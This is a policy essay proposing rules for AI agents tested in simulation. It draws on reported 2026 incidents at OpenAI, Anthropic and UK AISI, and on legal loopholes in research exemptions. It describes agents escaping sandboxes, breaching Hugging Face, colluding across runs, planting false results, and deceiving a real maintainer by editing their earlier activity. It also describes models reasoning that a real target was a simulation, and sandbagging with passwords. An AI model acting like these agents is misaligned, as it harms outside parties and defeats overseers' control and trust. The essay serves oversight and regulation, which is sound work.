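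Developers switch off classifiers in capability tests because blocking can change the model's score, but a monitor that only observes the model and raises an alarm leaves the score unchanged. A rule could therefore let developers remove blocking safeguards during a contained evaluation but require them to keep the monitors on.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That alert would have come more than nine days before the one staff eventually acted on. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it refers to the monitors OpenAI was using in August, which the company had improved, with hindsight, to find this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, which staff had declined to do on 27 June.

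Monitoring is itself imperfect, so a law should never treat a monitored test as if it were a closed one.

### Later cases and pauses

OpenAI slowed its work on new models in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

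The case of the German website came to light in September. Then, on the 20th, a research model gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent working on a search task used a misconfigured service to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

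Detection time had fallen from eleven and a half days in July to 15 minutes. Stopping the agent now took longer than detecting it. In August OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm. If this alert counted as severe, staff took about five times that limit to stop the agent.

### Five duties

A rule for agents under test could require developers to monitor continuously, give someone the authority to halt a run, preserve records, notify victims and regulators, and review what went wrong before restarting. Each duty corresponds to a signal that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

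| Duty | What OpenAI missed | What the duty would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Agents regained internet access on 8 July, and no alert led staff to them until 19 July | An alarm for any connection outside the permitted list, and someone on call to answer it |
| Authority to halt | On 27 June staff saw agents misusing the package store and let the run go on | Stopping the run unless staff could quickly show that the alarm was false |
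| Preserved records | OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the servers that held them | Continuous copies in storage that no agent can reach |
| Notice | In May, agents used leaked login details belonging to Hugging Face's users | A warning to Hugging Face more than six weeks before the intrusion |
| Review before restart | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, although the leaders in charge did not understand the message board | An explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a repair of the flaw |

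The law should tie alarms to agents crossing boundaries, since staff running a hacking evaluation can easily dismiss an alert about hacking. They have less excuse to dismiss an alert that an agent has contacted another run it should be isolated from or created its own administrator account. OpenAI is now writing a list of triggers that includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. Agents had done both before the alert on 27 June.

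#### Who can stop a run

The person on call should be able to stop a run without asking the researchers who need its results. Anyone who wants the run to continue after an alarm should have to get approval from a senior person outside the project and record the reason. This would stop some harmless runs, and the developer would lose computing time and perhaps miss a deadline. But if a harmful run continues, much of the harm falls on strangers.

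Even 30 minutes may be too long once an agent has live access. On 11 July, an agent posted Hugging Face's secrets on the message board 26 minutes after they were first exposed, and hundreds of other agents could use them from there. Software should therefore stop a run automatically when an agent makes a forbidden connection, and people should decide whether to restart it.

A halt also has to reach every copy of the model, so a developer needs to know everywhere the model is running before claiming to have stopped it. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version.

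A doctoral student with one offline computer can meet the duties to monitor and halt an agent by staying in the room, ready to switch the computer off.

#### Keeping the evidence

Agents have a reason to tamper with records if they think the records affect their score. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, contained false results planted by agents. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the transcripts differed from those logs. An inspector should therefore compare the transcripts with the network logs.

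Records also need accurate times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct when each action happened with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate most of the timestamps. Relying on estimates would be a serious weakness in a dispute about how long a company had known of an attack.

#### Telling victims and regulators

A developer should warn an organisation as soon as there is good evidence that an agent has reached the organisation's systems or is using its users' login details. The first message can be short. Hugging Face, for example, could have cancelled the leaked login details without knowing which model had found them or why.

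OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly, on the day it made the link, but it could have made the link sooner. When an organisation reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent, every developer that was running hacking tests at the time should search its records for connections to that organisation. If OpenAI had done this on 17 July, when it was already in contact with Hugging Face, the two companies might have identified the agent three days earlier.

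Full explanations take longer than warnings. Within days of the announcement, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for far more detail "so we can learn from it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement. A law could set a deadline in hours for the warning and a separate deadline in weeks for the explanation.

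The "kill switch" bill in the House of Representatives shows how an exemption for tests can defeat a reporting duty. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news analysis, large developers would have to report certain events, including a loss of control, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym is structured testing, so under the bill OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though the sponsors cite that attack as a reason for the bill. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI. Legislators could fix the bill by ending the exemption when an agent affects anything outside the test.

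#### Before a test starts again

OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after it took the package store offline. It had blocked the route it knew about, but it was still testing persistent agents that had learned to look for other routes, and they found one within about a day. A review before restart should therefore cover what the agents were trying to do. It should also repeat the supervised escape attempt that Anthropic recommends, using an equally capable agent.

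OpenAI handled a different case better that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company turned those failures into new evaluations. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company then restored limited access. The September pause also led to changes in the barriers before work resumed.

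In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually be as thorough as aviation safety cases, but concedes that this will be difficult. The proposal covers training, but a law should apply the same idea to evaluations, since the tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July were not training runs.

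### OpenAI's measures since the incident

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the work and calls the security team.

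Control Room, a central system, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if an experiment has no stop function of its own. If Control Room itself fails, the output of the most advanced models stops too. This is a good design because an agent cannot keep itself running by disabling the system. But the 35 seconds start with the order. In September, most of the delay came between a person starting to look at the alert and the work stopping, so the automatic stop may prove more useful than the fast manual one.

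OpenAI also has its strongest models attack its barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The company can repair these flaws before an agent uses them outside these tests. The models still found such flaws months after the July incident, which is a strong reason to keep watching environments after they are repaired.

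During internal deployment, employees use a model for real work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI tests its most advanced models before this stage and monitors all use of them during it. A rule limited to tests would not apply at this stage, even though these agents have live access every day.

Of the five duties, OpenAI has done most on monitoring and halting. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Notice remains largely at the company's discretion. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident, but if people disagree, an internal safety group decides. Victims and regulators have no part in that decision.

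OpenAI can also change these measures at any time, and its competitors don't have to adopt them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards, and calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements.

### What outside assessors can see

Only OpenAI has given a full account of why nobody stopped the agents sooner. Its agreement with METR and Redwood Research limited their investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The late-May warning came before that period, and although the alert of 27 June fell within it, the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, a question that is important in California's lawsuit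 against the company.

Within those limits, OpenAI supplied unredacted transcripts, answered the investigators' questions and gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided another set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report as a result. An assessor who sees only what a company selects in the first week may get a misleading picture, even if the company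 is honest.

A company can discover an incident while preparing material for outside investigators, before they read any of it. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

Both companies chose to let METR investigate. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because a developer could not respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the next investigation. The law could also include the company's response in the scope of every investigation, starting with the first warning anyone there received.

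## What results from a simulation show about real-world behaviour

A rule could let developers give an agent live access once it passes simulated tests, much as California makes carmakers test in controlled conditions before they use public roads. Such a rule works only if the test results carry over to real settings. That depends largely on whether the test measures what an agent can do (its capability) or what it will do (its tendency).

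### Capability and tendency

Success in a simulation is good evidence of capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, and the July incidents showed that other Claude models could use similar skills on real companies. But a practice network may be easier to attack than a real one, for example if nobody is defending it, so a high score does not mean an agent could get past a bank's security team.

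A tester learns less from an agent's failure than from its success, because the agent may have lacked time or a tool. OpenAI describes a model built for long tasks that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. Testers who ran the new model for only half an hour would probably have found nothing wrong.

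An agent's tendencies are harder to measure because they change with the circumstances. In the ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the unauthorised message board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned for longer. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. The same model could therefore pass a test of short, easy tasks but fail one with long, impossible tasks.

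| Difference from real use | Effect on evidence of capability | Effect on evidence of tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A practice network may be easier or harder to attack than a real one | The agent may act differently because it thinks the setting is fake |
| Stakes | Usually small, because the task needs the same skill | The agent may take risks with play money that it would not take with real money |
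| Safeguards | If they are on, a failure may only show that they worked | If they are off, the test may overstate how often a customer's agent would misbehave |

If an agent makes 10,000 independent simulated purchases without one unauthorised payment, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of unauthorised payments is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would be only (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. But this limit applies only to purchases like the simulated ones. If no simulated seller tried to trick the agent, the test does not show how it would deal with a dishonest one.

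### What a pass can support

Singh and colleagues offer a framework for deciding what a sandbox can validly test. They treat a sandbox as an experiment on a stand-in for the real system, and say the experiment's results support a claim about real use only if certain assumptions hold. They group these assumptions under fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance.

For the purchasing agent, an inspector could ask whether the simulated shop reproduces whatever affects the agent's payments (fidelity), and whether the test included enough kinds of seller and order (coverage). The records would have to show any unauthorised payment (observability), and the agent must not have been able to reach anything outside the test (containment). There should also be a reason to expect the same behaviour with real money (transfer), and a record of who supervised the test and approved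 its conclusions (governance).

Singh and colleagues combine the evidence by a "weakest-link rule", so a very realistic simulated shop cannot make up for poor records. They warn against "over-claiming", or treating results from a limited test as a guarantee about real use. A regulator could avoid this by permitting only what the test examined, such as buying office supplies from listed sellers under a fixed spending cap.

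When agents are tested in simulation, the weakest step is probably the inference from the results to real-world behaviour. Unlike a car's brakes, an agent might detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

### How three Claude models reacted to real systems

In the July incidents, Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environments had internet access by mistake. The models reacted differently as evidence grew that their targets were real. Anthropic later replayed parts of each run with altered evidence to see what would change the model's behaviour.

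| Model | Reaction during the incident | What the replays added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company and continued | It responded to signs that it lacked permission, not to signs that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that the internet was real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation | Stronger evidence changed what it wrote much more than what it did |
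| Unreleased research model | Decided that the internet was a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped | It usually did not stop |

When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7 at various points in its run, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be on the company's site. It reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the name matched. In replays, the model acted against the site about two-thirds of the time, whether or not Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

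Anthropic reported in July that Mythos 5 wrote early in a run that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged about 1% of the evidence to be from real systems.

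In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised this to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it received an unmistakable message that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

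In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for "cautious optimism". But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. It might never stop if its decisions were closely linked, and Anthropic does not know which case is more likely.

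As Anthropic warned in July, the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, so the newest one stopping does not show that newer models are safer. A fairer comparison, which gave several models the same moments from the transcripts, had mixed results. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, held back on its next turn in roughly 75% to 85% of replays in each of the three cases. Claude Opus 5 always held back in Mythos 5's situation but almost never in the research model's.

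### Why a rule cannot rely on what a model believes

A model can misjudge whether its setting is simulated or real, and Opus 4.7 shows that a model can also judge correctly and continue anyway. It is also hard for an inspector to find out what a model believes. In September, Anthropic said that its July claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude wrote. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that examine a model's internal activity found only weak signs that it had unspoken doubts.

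Asking a model what it would do is not a much better guide to its real-world behaviour. In 225 answers (75%), the research model answered that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

Telling a model that it is in a simulation can itself cause harm. Anthropic tested something close to this by inserting statements into the research model's reasoning after it had recognised the real company. The model never stopped after a statement that the internet was simulated, stopped 14% of the time after a neutral statement, and always stopped after a statement that the situation was real. An operator's prompt might have a smaller effect than words placed in the model's own reasoning, but in the actual incidents the false claim came from the prompt.

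Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. In one training task, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. It was correct that it was in a sandbox, but the same reasoning would be dangerous if it mistook a real setting for one.

The law should therefore apply the same duties whatever the model believed, and an operator should not be able to use having told the model that nothing was real as a defence. Operators can also give agents an approved way to give up. When Anthropic added a command for abandoning a broken task, the research model used it every time, within four turns of losing its original target. Instructions alone are less dependable. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays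 when it was the most recent message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

UK AISI ran its exercise to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Each agent worked alone on a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a virtual machine separated from the institute's other systems. Agents had internet access so that they could download tools and so that their access would match that of a capable human attacker.

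The total of ten runs with unauthorised action on the live internet, out of 122, hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

An agent running on Mythos 5 invented identities to influence open-source maintainers. When someone warned that the code it had submitted was malware, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and a maintainer refused to accept it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

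It is unclear whether the agent knew that the person was real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's dangers, told Reuters that the agent had acted with "apparent awareness" that its target was a real person. The institute calls the evidence mixed, which seems the safer conclusion.

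Accounts of the agents' instructions also differ. Out-Law, citing the institute's technical paper, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* that, according to OpenAI, both of its agent's actions involved internet use that the prompt forbade. Ignoring a ban suggests worse tendencies in a model than doing something nobody had mentioned.

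The study does not establish a general rate of misbehaviour. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that their rate is low. Even if those runs had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of almost 7%.

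### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The usual worry is that models will behave better when they think they are being tested. Suppose an agent makes unauthorised payments in 1% of the settings it takes to be real and in none of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate in real use.

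Simulated hacking tests can instead overstate how badly a model would behave in a real setting. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, which it ran 150 times with each model, every severely harmful act came from a model that had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. The model might have behaved better in a real setting. The software running the test is also designed to provoke misbehaviour. A regulator cannot correct for evaluation awareness just by making the pass mark stricter, because nobody knows whether a given result overstates or understates real-world misbehaviour.

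System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, leave this uncertainty unresolved. Anthropic cites tests in the Mythos 5 card as evidence that models do not always write down all their reasoning, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that newer models still sometimes interpret evidence to suit a preferred action, though much less often than older ones.

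The choice of test matters as well. Anthropic built three simulations from the summer's incidents, with these results for four of its models:

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other work | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
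| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A regulator who used only the simulated attack on Hugging Face would have passed Mythos 5, which had already broken into a real company's systems. The test can catch a misbehaving model, since one that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs, but passing it is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different exercise.

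Anthropic got no warning about Mythos 5 from its pre-release tests either. The company had trained two versions, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Both versions might well have met a pass mark set by law.

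### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym a hundred times less often with its production software and standing instructions than with the simpler prompts it uses in research. In its report, OpenAI describes the production set-up as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

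The finding suggests that an agent's tendencies depend on the whole set-up as well as the model. A regulator should therefore test an agent with the software, instructions and tools it will have in use, and require a new test if the developer changes them. The finding also suggests that results from a model without these protections can greatly overstate the danger from ordinary customers' agents.

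A hundredfold reduction does not by itself make an agent safe, because the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If that rate were 50%, up to 50 runs in every 10,000 would still end in a compromise. OpenAI says that the rate "can" drop this far, so the average reduction may be smaller. The experiments covered one kind of task and did not address cases where someone steals the model and removes the instructions, or capability tests in which the developer leaves them out on purpose.

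A safeguard's value can vary widely between incidents. Anthropic's coding product has a classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they happen. According to Anthropic, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal hacking exercise.

### Realism against safety

Testing an agent with real websites, people and money would reveal the most about its tendencies, but would also be the most likely to hurt someone. In its exercise, UK AISI saw behaviour it had not seen before, but the exercise imposed on people who had never agreed to take part. Developers can try to get the same information from replicas of the web, live trials that expand in stages, or monitoring after release.

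Replicas are the safest of these if they are closed, and developers can rerun them for every new model. They work well for measuring skills and for checking whether a known failure has gone away. They are less useful for finding new failures, because somebody has to think of the situation first. Before the incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It built one afterwards.

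Replicas are also hard to make convincing. Anthropic notes that messages from invented people can reveal that a scenario is a test, because a language model wrote them. Better replicas would help, but they could also give an agent on the real internet more reason to conclude that it is in a replica, as the research model did.

A staged live trial avoids that problem because the surroundings are real. It could begin with websites and accounts owned by the tester or by participating organisations, with a low spending cap and someone ready to stop the agent. The regulator would then widen access step by step, as with driverless cars. UK AISI has moved in this direction since July. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test, and it is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

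Small trials will miss rare failures. A thousand supervised purchases without a mistake would still be compatible with a true rate of about three unauthorised payments per thousand. Tests of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off belong in closed environments rather than trials, since a single success in a trial could harm a stranger.

Monitoring after release covers far more situations than any trial, but it may detect a failure only after it has harmed someone. It also has to follow a long task as a whole because, as OpenAI points out, controls that judge one action at a time do not suit agents that work for days. The results also depend on whether the monitor can see the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning and about 50% without it. For the research model, it detected harm only when it could see the reasoning.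 A developer should therefore run both kinds of check.

A rule on live access could combine simulated tests, staged live trials and monitoring. Passing the simulated tests should qualify an agent only for the first stage of a live trial, and a good record at each stage should qualify it for the next. Monitoring should continue for as long as the agent has access. If an agent fails a simulated test, the developer should have to explain the failure before the trial begins. "The agent knew it was a simulation" should not be enough, because the agent could mistake the real internet for a simulation.

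## Closing loopholes in an exemption for simulation

A developer that can describe its agents' work as simulation never has to pass a test for live access. If enough real work fits that description, the exemption leaves the rule with little effect. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), uses the term "avoision" for such conduct, where a firm follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They list ways firms could do this under the EU's AI Act, but found little documentation of any firm doing so. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect when they wrote.

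They also cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. That might ruin a university group but would barely affect a large developer, which is more likely to stretch an exemption to save time.

### Long-running use called testing

Suppose a developer gives 500 engineers an unreleased coding agent and calls this an evaluation. The engineers rate the agent's work, but they also put its code into the company's products. Ten months later the evaluation is still running, and the agent has never had to meet the rules for agents in use.

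Developers use unreleased models in their own work. In a passage Pistillo quotes from its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes deploying several versions late in training "for provisional internal use and evaluation", with more and more staff using them. The same versions served both purposes, so a regulator could not have distinguished use from testing by asking whether an evaluation was under way. But Anthropic published this itself, and nothing in the passage suggests that it chose the word "evaluation" to avoid a legal duty.

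Whaling is a documented case of a research label being used for something else. The international whaling treaty lets countries kill whales for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues cite an account of Japan routinely using this exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, so they did not need to establish what officials privately intended. They noted that the programme had no end date and had produced little published science. Japan stopped the programme and started a new one the following year.

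A written purpose and an end date would give a regulator similar evidence about an AI test, but they would not stop an operator from starting again under another name, as Japan's second programme shows. A regulator would learn more by asking whether anyone relies on the agent's output for ordinary work. Once the engineers ship code the agent wrote, the company is using the agent, however carefully they rate its work.

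### Splitting a project

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), describes a tactic called "model-splitting". In their example, which they stress is hypothetical, a company divides a medical diagnosis platform into three systems. It submits the one that prepares images for an approved real-world trial and keeps the two that make diagnoses in the laboratory, under the research exemption. The laboratory systems can then benefit from hospital conditions even though no authority has examined these systems.

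A developer could split an agent in the same way. Suppose it declares a payment agent that is approved to spend up to €50 at a time in real shops. A second agent, which decides what to buy, stays on a supposedly isolated server, and a program copies its shopping list to the payment agent every night. The second agent is then spending real money. The connection clause drafted earlier would cover this arrangement because it includes indirect connections, but an inspector who looked only at the second server might miss the link. The law should therefore treat parts that exchange instructions or results as a single agent.

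The AI Act's wording may allow another kind of split, because its exemption for science covers systems *or* models. Pistillo points out that this leaves unclear how the Act applies when a developer puts a commercial general-purpose model inside a system built only for science. One of the two might fall outside the Act, though Pistillo notes that another commentary reads the "or" differently.

A company could also divide the work between itself and a university. Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, warned of this while the Act was still a draft. Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024) summarise her chapter in their *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023* as arguing that private actors will work with public institutions to benefit from exemptions meant to protect public goods. According to Aalborg University's announcement of a talk by Colonna, *The AI Act's Research Exemption*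 (2023), the problem arises because the law does not account for how many public and private organisations take part in modern research.

The warning is plausible, but such partnerships are not suspicious in themselves. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders only pay for projects that have a company partner. An exemption based on containment avoids this problem, because a sealed network protects outsiders equally well whether a company or a university owns it.

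### Live data in a closed system

In another hypothetical from Meszaros and colleagues, developers claim to be testing in a fully controlled simulation but regularly add small amounts of live data. In a third, called "silent data capture", a device in a hospital room streams conversations between patients and doctors to a laboratory, where a model makes predictions that nobody at the hospital sees.

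Meszaros and colleagues think the legal status of the hospital device depends on its purpose. If the developer is building a diagnostic tool, running it silently may count as real-world testing. If the developer is only checking the hardware or the data transfer, the work may still count as laboratory development.

The exception for one-way feeds proposed earlier would cover both set-ups, as long as the agent cannot send anything out. The hospital device intrudes on patients by recording them, and data protection law applies to the recording whatever the agent does. An exemption that permits one-way feeds should therefore say that it does not authorise collecting the data.

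A feed can also change during a project. A developer might refresh a simulated market once a day, then every minute, and then let the agent choose which prices to fetch. By that point the feed is no longer one-way, although the project may still be a simulation in name and on paper. Checking the feed only at the start would miss this change.

### People who carry out an agent's advice

A company could run an agent on a sealed network to manage a simulated copy of a warehouse. Every morning the agent would produce a list of orders, and a clerk would type them into the company's real purchasing system. The company could then say that the agent only gives advice.

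Yew and colleagues call such a person a "human veneer". They predict that firms will add people to AI systems so they can argue that the systems are not autonomous enough for the Act to cover. A firm might also place the person outside the EU, so that a human decision reaches European users instead of an AI's output. As support, they point to American medical devices, where scholars have argued that a firm can sometimes avoid regulation by having a medical professional review the device's output. They add that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the reviewer may not make anyone safer.

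Something similar has already happened openly. As part of an experiment, Andon Labs staff restocked Anthropic's office shop at Claude's request. There is no sign that they were trying to avoid a rule.

Under the wording proposed earlier, a person who carries out an agent's requests counts as a connection. The company will reply that its clerk makes independent decisions. Records can help settle whether the clerk does. If the clerk approved 2,990 of 3,000 orders, the agent's orders may have been sound, but if each approval took two seconds, the clerk was not reviewing them.

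A ban on using an exempt agent's output in operations would make this argument unnecessary, because the company could not place the orders until it met the ordinary rules. The ban would need exceptions, such as leaving someone free to report a serious flaw that an agent in a closed test finds in software hospitals use.

### Building the capability first

A developer could spend eight months training an agent to take over simulated bank networks, truthfully tell the regulator that the agent has never accessed a real one, and then connect it to the internet for an afternoon in the ninth month.

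A rule on conduct applies in full that afternoon, while a rule on capability that exempts simulated training has already failed, as in the earlier comparison of two rules. The claim about emptied rules is most clearly right for this route, which requires no dishonesty.

A legislator can respond by setting a capability ceiling above which the exemption no longer covers training. Capability is hard to measure, however, because a developer can train a model to hide it. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to score badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. They compare this to the devices Volkswagen fitted to its cars to reduce emissions during official tests, though the password models were only a demonstration. A ceiling based on computing power would avoid this trick, but a developer could then use a large model to train a smaller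 one that performs nearly as well and stays below the limit.

The exemption should also say what happens to the agent after the test. Pistillo quotes guidance on the EU's chemicals rules that lists waste collection and disposal as an example of controlled conditions. A trained model also remains after an experiment. If it is above the ceiling, the developer should have to delete it or keep it under the rules for dangerous models.

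### Contractors and other countries

When a developer hires a contractor to test an agent, the developer can say that the contractor ran the test, and the contractor can say that the developer supplied the agent. Yew and colleagues describe a precedent in data protection, where Microsoft argued that schools, rather than Microsoft, had to tell students how their data was used. The AI incidents of 2026 produced a similar dispute, in which Meta blamed Irregular for the open connection in its test. There is no evidence that Meta or anyone else hired Irregular to escape a legal duty, and developers have good reasons to use outside testers.

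Meszaros and colleagues imagine a Belgian company that trains a medical model and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India. They think this and their other hypothetical tactics are unlikely to succeed, because the AI Act covers systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the provider is. That reasoning applies to a company that serves European patients from a server abroad, but not to their own example, in which the people at risk are in India.

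Google made a related argument when users sued it under Illinois's biometric privacy law, claiming that the law did not apply because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. A law on agents could similarly apply both where the operator runs an agent and where its effects occur. A legislature could also require developers that sell in its market to show that their foreign tests met the same conditions. This requirement would cover Anthropic or OpenAI, but not a laboratory with no interest in selling there.

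### The risk of making the exemption too narrow

American patent law shows that courts can stop a research exemption from becoming a loophole. Yew and colleagues note that several defendants tried and failed to use the law's exception for experiments to cover work that brought in revenue. But the courts read the exception so narrowly that it now gives universities little protection. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that even a non-profit university's research can further its "legitimate business", which includes educating students and attracting grants.

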